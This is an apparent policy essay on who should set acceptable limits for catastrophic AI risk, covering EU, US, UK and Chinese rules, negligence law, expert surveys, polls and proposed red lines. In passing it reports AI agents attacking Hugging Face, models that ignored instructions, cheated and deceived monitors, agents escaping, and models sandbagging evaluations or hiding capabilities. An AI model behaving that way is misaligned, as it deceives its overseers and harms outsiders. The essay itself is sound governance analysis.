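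Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act, because the Code is only one way to do so, according to a statement by the Code's chairs reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The Act's duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, and providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce the duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

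### California and New York

California's legislature tried a more direct limit in 2024. Its bill SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have barred a developer from releasing such a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure costing at least $500 million.

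The bill did not define "unreasonable" as a probability. In a dispute, a court would have had to weigh the danger against the precautions the developer could have taken. Such a standard can become stricter as safeguards improve, without a new law. But developers would have had little guidance until courts decided the first cases, and two careful companies could have reached opposite conclusions about the same model.

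Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it selected models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model's use was risky. These are familiar objections to compute thresholds, but they are weaker against the standard of unreasonable risk, because lawmakers could have applied that standard to models chosen in another way.

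A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework uses nearly the same harm thresholds.

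These figures set a severity but not a limit on how often such an incident may happen. Britain's criterion for large industrial accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency, 1 in 5,000 a year. The closest equivalent in California's law is the word "material". A developer that estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an incident must decide whether that is material, and even if it is, the law does not forbid the release.

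The law instead requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before release or extensive internal use. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

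Because the law enforces a company's own promises, a cautious lawyer has a reason to keep numbers out of the framework, although Stelling and her colleagues marked companies down for leaving them out. If a company promises that attempts to trick its model will succeed less than 1% of the time, and they succeed 2% of the time, the attorney general has a clear case. The same 2% may break no promise if the company promised only "appropriate" safeguards.

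*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the choices California makes in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere. One such choice is how closely officials check whether a company has followed its framework. The law also requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions each year, which could correct an outdated compute threshold. That would change which companies the law covers, but not how much risk they may accept.

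New York also began with a stricter rule. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that replaced this prohibition with requirements modelled on California's. Large developers must publish and follow safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

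Congress could override both laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and displace state AI laws. The power to block a release would go further than anything in SB 53, but officials would need some way to decide which models were unsafe.

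### How courts judge risk after harm

Courts can judge a company's risk-taking even if no statute sets a limit. In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their loss. The court decides after the harm has occurred whether the company took reasonable care, but it should consider only what the company knew or could have known at the time.

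The best-known account of reasonable care comes from a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on three things: the probability of an accident (P), the loss it would cause (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if:

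B < P × L

Suppose a company's AI agents have a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1 billion of damage to outsiders, and better isolation would cut the chance to 1 in 500. The isolation would prevent $8 million of expected damage. Under Hand's formula, a company that leaves it out is negligent if it costs $5 million but not if it costs $12 million. A British operator under the ALARP test, with costs allowed to reach twice the benefit, would have to install it even at $12 million, because the limit would be $16 million.

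Judges and juries seldom calculate Hand's formula. They usually ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the formula describes the considerations behind their answer. An accident can seem more foreseeable in hindsight than it was. Near misses also affect the judgement, because a company whose agents have already escaped once will find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected a second escape.

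California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used similar reasoning when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices. However, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists two claims, public nuisance and unfair competition, and neither is a negligence claim.

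A public nuisance is an unreasonable and substantial interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a clean river. California courts weigh the gravity of the harm against the social value of the conduct. This test is closer to a drug regulator's judgement than to a fixed limit. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's argument that OpenAI's conduct could endanger the public and critical infrastructure. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from those practices. If he wins, the order could in effect set a safety standard for one company before any catastrophe has happened.

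The unfair-competition claim depends less on how much risk is acceptable. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, and Boone quotes the complaint's list of models that ignored instructions, cheated, deceived monitors and attacked outsiders. A court can decide the claim by comparing what OpenAI told the public with what the company knew. As with SB 53, making more promises exposes a company to more legal challenges.

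OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. In negligence law, common practice is relevant but not decisive. In 1932 Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios for weather warnings, although most tugs carried none. OpenAI's argument would be stronger if it showed that no known safeguard would have prevented the attack, but the company would then have to explain why it ran the tests anyway.

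Lawsuits are much less effective against the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss to society is $10 billion, but the company cannot pay more than it has, so its expected loss is only $500 million. It would save money by refusing a $1 billion safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard's expected benefit to society is ten times its price.

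### The White House Accord

The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary agreements. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but decided not to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot compare any threshold in it with the companies' own.

On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January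 2027.

Internal controls usually set procedures, such as who must approve a decision and what records to keep, so the new standards could improve how companies apply their limits without settling what those limits should be. Since the Accord is voluntary, a company that missed a deadline would face political pressure but no penalty under the agreement.

### A proposed federal hazard scale

An unsigned policy paper from November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, proposes moving the classification of models from companies to the federal government. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would define a scale of hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would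 test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

The paper's approach is modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. The department categorizes a facility mainly by how much radioactive material it holds, and therefore by how far an accident could spread harm. Biologists choose a biosafety level based on the organism and the work they plan to do with it. Both scales sort hazards by what could go wrong and require stronger protection for the worse ones, rather than starting from a tolerated probability of disaster.

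OpenAI, Google and Meta each use different words for the ability that triggers safeguards, a problem that a common scale would fix. A scale could also help courts, which, according to the paper, face more uncertainty in deciding who is liable when there are no agreed standards. A judge could compare a company's precautions with those required for its model's level.

The difficulty is measuring a model's ability to help with an attack. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but they have no comparable unit for this ability, and a model may deliberately underperform in the tests that would classify it. Six months also looks optimistic, given that American nuclear regulators spent seven years trying to define a "large release". The agencies could publish a rough scale in that time, but they would have to revise it often. They would still have to decide how much remaining risk to allow once a model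 has the required safeguards.

The paper's proposal, which has no legal force, would place federal examiners inside the companies, with full access to facilities and models. They would review safeguards while developers build a model, but would not oversee business decisions or content moderation. For AI used in high-risk military and intelligence work, the proposal would add independent testing before use. Contractors that knowingly hid serious risks or recklessly ignored warnings could face civil penalties for the resulting harm.

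### Britain's missing definitions

Britain has no law specifically for frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth*, which the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The first is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. Others include the lack of any power to demand access to a model, independently verify a company's safety claims or stop a release.

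The AI Security Institute is not a regulator and can test a model only if the developer cooperates. If the institute considered a model too dangerous and the developer disagreed, officials would have no agreed limit to cite and no power to enforce one. Giving them the power to halt a release without defining the limit would leave each decision to their discretion.

The committee concluded that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research institutions. It recommended that ministers publish a strategy showing how existing and new laws would work together. The committee thought five approaches might be necessary:

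- targeted rules for known risks
- a legal duty on developers to prevent harm
- digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights are breached
- criminal penalties for using models to cause harm
- an international convention on AI safety

A duty to prevent harm would need a limit, because no developer can prevent every harm. British safety law has a well-tested one. Since 1974, it has required employers to protect the public from their activities "so far as is reasonably practicable", which courts interpret through the ALARP test. Parliament could extend the phrase to AI without setting a numerical risk threshold. Inspectors would still need to know which safeguards were practicable and roughly how much harm each would prevent, and they have much less experience with AI than with chemical plants.

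The prime minister, Andy Burnham, answered questions from the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 30 November. In the transcript Byrne published, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham reads from a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute. The institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that nobody knew how far this would go. Burnham indicated that agreement on international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The committee's first gap could therefore remain open for some time.

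### China's grades and content tests

China has set numerical limits for what chatbots write, but not for catastrophic risks. A national standard in effect since November 2025 sets pass marks for generative AI services. In a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, at least 90% of a model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Forbidden content includes threats to state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators rely on it to assess public chatbots, which must register before launch.

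The 95% figure matches xAI's old limit on restricted queries and shares its flaw of counting trivial and dangerous answers equally. But the Chinese rule comes from a public body and also limits excessive refusals, so a developer cannot pass by building a model that refuses everything.

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* in September 2026 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework gives development and safety equal weight but calls innovation the first priority. One of its five principles is to prevent loss of control. Its preface warns that AI is beginning to speed up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether this outruns their ability to predict and control it.

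The framework has an appendix on grading risks and another on managing AI agents. The 2025 edition graded risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. These factors help officials decide which systems need the most attention, but they do not give a probability of harm. An experimental model that few people use could get a low score for scale and still be able to escape from its laboratory. The framework is guidance, so departing from it is not in itself illegal.

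### The Paris Call

No international agreement sets a common risk limit. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which contains no deadlines. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate".

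Shared alerts could still help set a limit later, because governments that reported incidents in the same way could start building the complete incident count that analysts lack. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the count would omit incidents involving many of the most capable models.

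## Who should set the limit

Without a common limit on catastrophic AI risk, each company in effect decides how much danger everyone else must live with. How likely a model is to cause a catastrophe is a technical question that evidence could in principle answer, but whether that likelihood is acceptable is a political one, because it depends on what people value and on who gains and loses. For the same reason, an engineer who knows a reactor's exact accident rate has no special authority to decide whether a town should live beside it.

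Heads of AI companies currently answer both questions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned probabilities of about 10% to 25% for an AI catastrophe and continue to build the technology. One reason they give is that others would build it anyway. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Elon Musk has explained his own participation this way. Even if their estimates are right, nobody authorized these executives to take that risk for other people.

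Experts also disagree on the technical question of how large the risk is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that individual experts' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe range from effectively zero to 99%. Two experts could therefore agree that society should accept at most a 1% chance and still disagree about whether a particular model meets that limit.

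Values also affect the estimate itself. Raman and colleagues point out that a rich country might be able to afford damage to its infrastructure that would be catastrophic for a poorer one. Defining "catastrophe" is therefore already part of the political decision.

### Exposure without consent

A farmer who has never used a chatbot and owns no AI shares cannot opt out of the risk from AI the way a patient can refuse a drug. The farmer is as exposed to that risk as the chief executive of an AI company but gains much less from the technology.

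Specialists recognise this mismatch. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they judged AI users and the public most vulnerable, but placed primary responsibility on developers and on governance bodies such as governments and regulators. One comment on the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, was that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

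Requiring everyone's consent would not work. If 99.99% of eight billion people agreed to a risk, 800,000 would still refuse, and any one of them could stop the project. The same rule would have prevented airliners from flying over houses. Democracies usually handle this problem by voting. People tolerate decisions they voted against because they had a say and can try to remove the government at the next election.

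A national legislature represents only its own country's citizens. Suppose the US Congress accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone in return for faster economic growth. Of the eight million expected deaths, about 340,000 would be American. The rest, about 96%, would be among people with no vote in the decision. Children and future generations have no vote either. Sharing the profits abroad would make the bargain fairer, but the recipients would still not have agreed to it.

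### Companies, governments, international bodies and public panels

Developers know their models best, see test results first, and can add a safeguard within days, while Europe's rules for high-risk systems will start to apply more than three years after legislators passed them. The main objection to letting developers set the limit is that they profit from a lenient one. Raman and her co-authors conclude that industry cannot set risk tolerances alone, and cite a study in which 51% to 78% of experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds.

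National regulators are more accountable because they have to give reasons, courts can overturn their decisions, and voters can replace the politicians who appoint them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) says that regulators should in principle set the acceptable level through democratically legitimate processes, and that until they do, developers should consult the public and seek official guidance. But a regulator answers only to one country's voters, and its government may want a loose limit to help national companies stay ahead of foreign ones. Accountability also doesn't guarantee trust. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll in which Americans had little confidence in either main party to manage AI.

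An international body could represent more of the people at risk, since an epidemic or a self-copying program would cross borders. A common limit would also remove the advantage a country gains by setting a looser one. Enforcement would be difficult because the countries with the most advanced AI have the most to lose from a strict limit and can refuse to join. The United States and China both stayed out of the Paris Call, which is much less demanding.

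A public panel would bring together ordinary people, perhaps chosen by lot, to hear evidence for several days and recommend a limit. Its members would not be selling AI products or running for office. Critics usually object that they lack technical knowledge. This is a good reason not to ask them how likely a catastrophe is, but a weaker reason not to ask which risks are worth taking, and juries already decide cases that depend on medical evidence. A more serious problem is that the panel's answer may depend on who chose the experts who briefed it. Voters also could not remove the panel if it chose badly.

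Governments could combine these strengths by dividing the work. Elected politicians would set the limit after hearing from a panel, an independent body would estimate the risk, and developers would choose the safeguards. But IDM reports that the experts' study warned of an "accountability sink", in which so many bodies share responsibility that none of them really has it. One institution would therefore need the final say, the role the Commons committee wanted for the British government.

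### The Oxford survey

The fullest evidence of specialists' views comes from the survey by Schuett and colleagues, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in August 2025. The researchers invited 379 people: 268 members of an expert network run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 111 AI researchers outside that network. The 166 who took part came from universities, government, business and civil society in roughly equal numbers. Nearly a third were in the United States, and another third in Britain, France or Canada.

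On the survey's scale from −2 to +2, their views on who should set thresholds were fairly clear:

| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

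The experts most strongly supported the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). They also wanted authorities to be able to enforce them (1.46). They favoured input from academics (1.43) and from the people most affected (1.04) more strongly than input from the general public (0.66).

They supported risk thresholds much like Britain's three bands, including the ALARP test. They were evenly split on whether a company that exceeds a threshold should automatically be barred from releasing its model (0.00), mainly because current risk estimates are unreliable. They strongly agreed that such a company should at least examine the model further (1.49).

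Respondents from business were less supportive than others of telling an independent public body when a model passes a capability threshold, averaging 0.50 against 1.33. They slightly opposed basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others supported it (0.70). Only about 25 respondents worked in business, so their averages are rough.

The support for panels should also be treated with some caution, because most of the people invited belonged to a network of officials, companies, academics and campaigners that advises on AI policy. They may understand the merits of such panels better than most people, but they may also favor panels because they are the kind of people who would sit on them.

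### When a company estimates its own risk

The experts' second-strongest agreement was that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They were nearly as worried that companies would play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44).

Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year and a company's first estimate is 1 in 5,000. The company could halve the risk with safeguards that take six months to build. It could also halve the estimate in an afternoon by assuming that only half as many terrorist groups would try to use the model. The company would meet the limit either way, but only the safeguards would make anyone safer. A stricter limit would not solve this, because the company could lower its estimate again.

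A company can obtain a risk estimate below the limit without lying, even when the true risk is above it. Suppose the true risk is twice the limit, and each honest estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the truth, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. One estimate has about a 15% chance of falling below the limit. If the company commissions five independent estimates and relies on the lowest, the chance rises to about 56%. The same thing can happen if five companies with equally dangerous models each make one honest estimate, because any company whose estimate falls below the limit will go ahead.

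Outside reviewers can catch weak arguments. METR, for example, found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support one of the company's ratings. But reviewers who start from a company's own analysis are more likely to find mistakes in it than dangers it left out, and a company can usually choose its reviewers and decide what they see. Accreditation lets someone other than the company decide who is competent, and the experts in the Oxford survey favoured verification by accredited third parties (1.28) over a system that also admitted unaccredited ones (0.46).

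Separate estimators would address the conflict more directly, because the company would not make the estimate. Pollution control provides good evidence for this. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran an experiment that instead randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a common fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

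AI regulators could copy the random assignment and the common fund, but they could not check a catastrophe estimate by taking a second reading. Few people have the skills to make such estimates, and many of them have worked for AI companies or may want to. A government estimator could also be biased towards caution, as critics say the FDA is.

Publishing the assumptions is the easiest remedy. Wisakanto and colleagues complain that current assessments often rest on selective testing and undocumented assumptions. If the company in the example had published its original number of terrorist groups, outsiders would notice when it halved the figure and could ask why. Stelling and colleagues also expect companies to explain any large departure from the risk levels that other industries accept, and gave one developer 0% for this. Some details of how an attack might work must stay secret, but a company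 can usually publish how many attackers it assumes and how often they would succeed without teaching anyone to make a weapon. For publication to work, somebody still needs the power to act when the company's answers are poor.

### How much risk the public would accept

Most polls measure how worried people are, which is a poor guide to how much risk they would accept. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone might be very concerned about a 1 in 1,000 chance and still think it worth taking. Questions that mention a trade-off are more useful. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Only 24% had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI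 companies.

An Australian survey of 933 people came closer to a numerical limit. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and that 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would not accept even a 1% risk in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. By comparison, a risk of up to 4.9% is acceptable for faster growth alone in Jones's model with γ at 2.

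These answers are hard to reconcile. Noetel gives the risk of death on a commercial flight as 1 in 30 million, so a 1% chance of catastrophe is 300,000 times as high. If everyone who did not refuse the 1% gamble would take it, at least 44% of the sample wanted aviation-level safety and would also accept that gamble. They may have changed their minds because the gamble came with large benefits, or they may associate aviation with careful engineering rather than a specific level of risk. In the question about delay, people who would wait ten years for the risk to fall to 0.5% may still find 0.5% too high. Noetel, who uses the results to argue for regulation, summarises the questions without quoting them. The survey is good evidence that Australians are cautious about AI, but a regulator could not derive a limit from it.

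Offering a middle option can change a poll's result considerably. A poll for Politico, reported by the Russian state agency Sputnik in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), found that 48% of Americans favoured pausing more advanced AI and 31% favoured continuing. When Quinnipiac offered four choices later that month, only 30% wanted to stop until developers' systems could be evaluated for safety, while 47% wanted to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Many people who chose a pause in the first poll might have chosen a slowdown if it had been offered.

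The Politico poll also found that 43% would accept falling behind other countries if it made AI safer, while 37% would take the risk to keep America's lead. Support for caution was much higher, at 86%, in Quinnipiac's question, which mentioned delay but no foreign rival.

Some poll results about AI change little with the wording or order of the questions. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them, even though 37% of people chose the middle answer when Pew offered one. YouGov got similar results when it repeated a 2023 poll about AI and the end of humanity with the questions in a different order.

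Tiny probabilities are harder to ask about. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked people how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next decade or two, using a slider that moved in steps of 1%. Someone who believed the chance was 1 in 10,000 could answer only 0% or 1%. If half of the people who believed this chose each answer, their average would be 0.5%, fifty times what they believed. Such a slider also can't distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a billion, although whether any frontier model is acceptable could depend on which of those limits is chosen.

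Survey results can depend on who is asked and which answers they can choose from, even when the question is nearly the same. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted a question from 2023, when the median answer among AI researchers was 5%. The audience at a Harvard event, choosing from ranges such as 40–60%, gave a median of about 50%. Most of the gap probably reflects who attends such an event, but the ranges, a change in the wording and two years of AI progress may also have contributed.

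The wording of a question may also affect specialists' estimates of risk. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disaster was 5% from AI in general but 10% from a failure to control AI, although the second is only one way the first could happen. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the more specific description may have made disaster seem more likely.

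A pollster could describe the same limit as "a 0.0001% chance of extinction each year" or as "8,000 expected deaths a year", and the second would probably sound much worse. Researchers could show people several versions and let them revise their answers, but this takes a public panel or the kind of long interview Fischhoff recommended.

### Banning conduct or capabilities outright

Governments could avoid choosing a probability by prohibiting certain things altogether. In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists proposed five such red lines, which Schuett and colleagues reproduce:

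- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help
- acting to increase its own power or influence unduly
- substantially helping people design weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things

The experts in the Oxford survey agreed that a company should pause development if a model crosses a red line (1.27). Raman et al. cite a study in which almost 97% of experts thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment as soon as a model breaches an intolerable-risk threshold.

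The main attraction of a ban is that a company cannot satisfy it by lowering its estimate of the risk. A ban is also easier to explain than a risk limit of one in 100 million, and polls suggest that some bans would be popular. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

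But applying words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" still requires much judgement. Whether OpenAI's agents crossed the proposed red line on cyberattacks when they broke into Hugging Face depends on how much damage counts as serious.

A ban on conduct may also trigger action too late, since an AI breaks it only by doing the forbidden thing. Banning the ability would allow earlier action, but testers would have to show that a model lacks it, and a model may hide what it can do. Many dangerous abilities are also useful. A model that can find unknown flaws in software can help an attacker exploit them or help the owner fix them first, so banning that ability would also take it away from defenders.

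A ban in one country could move the work to another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that halting the race would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments, which is much more than any agreement has achieved so far. Even a worldwide ban would need a procedure for lifting it if safety research improved. Whoever could lift the ban would have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.
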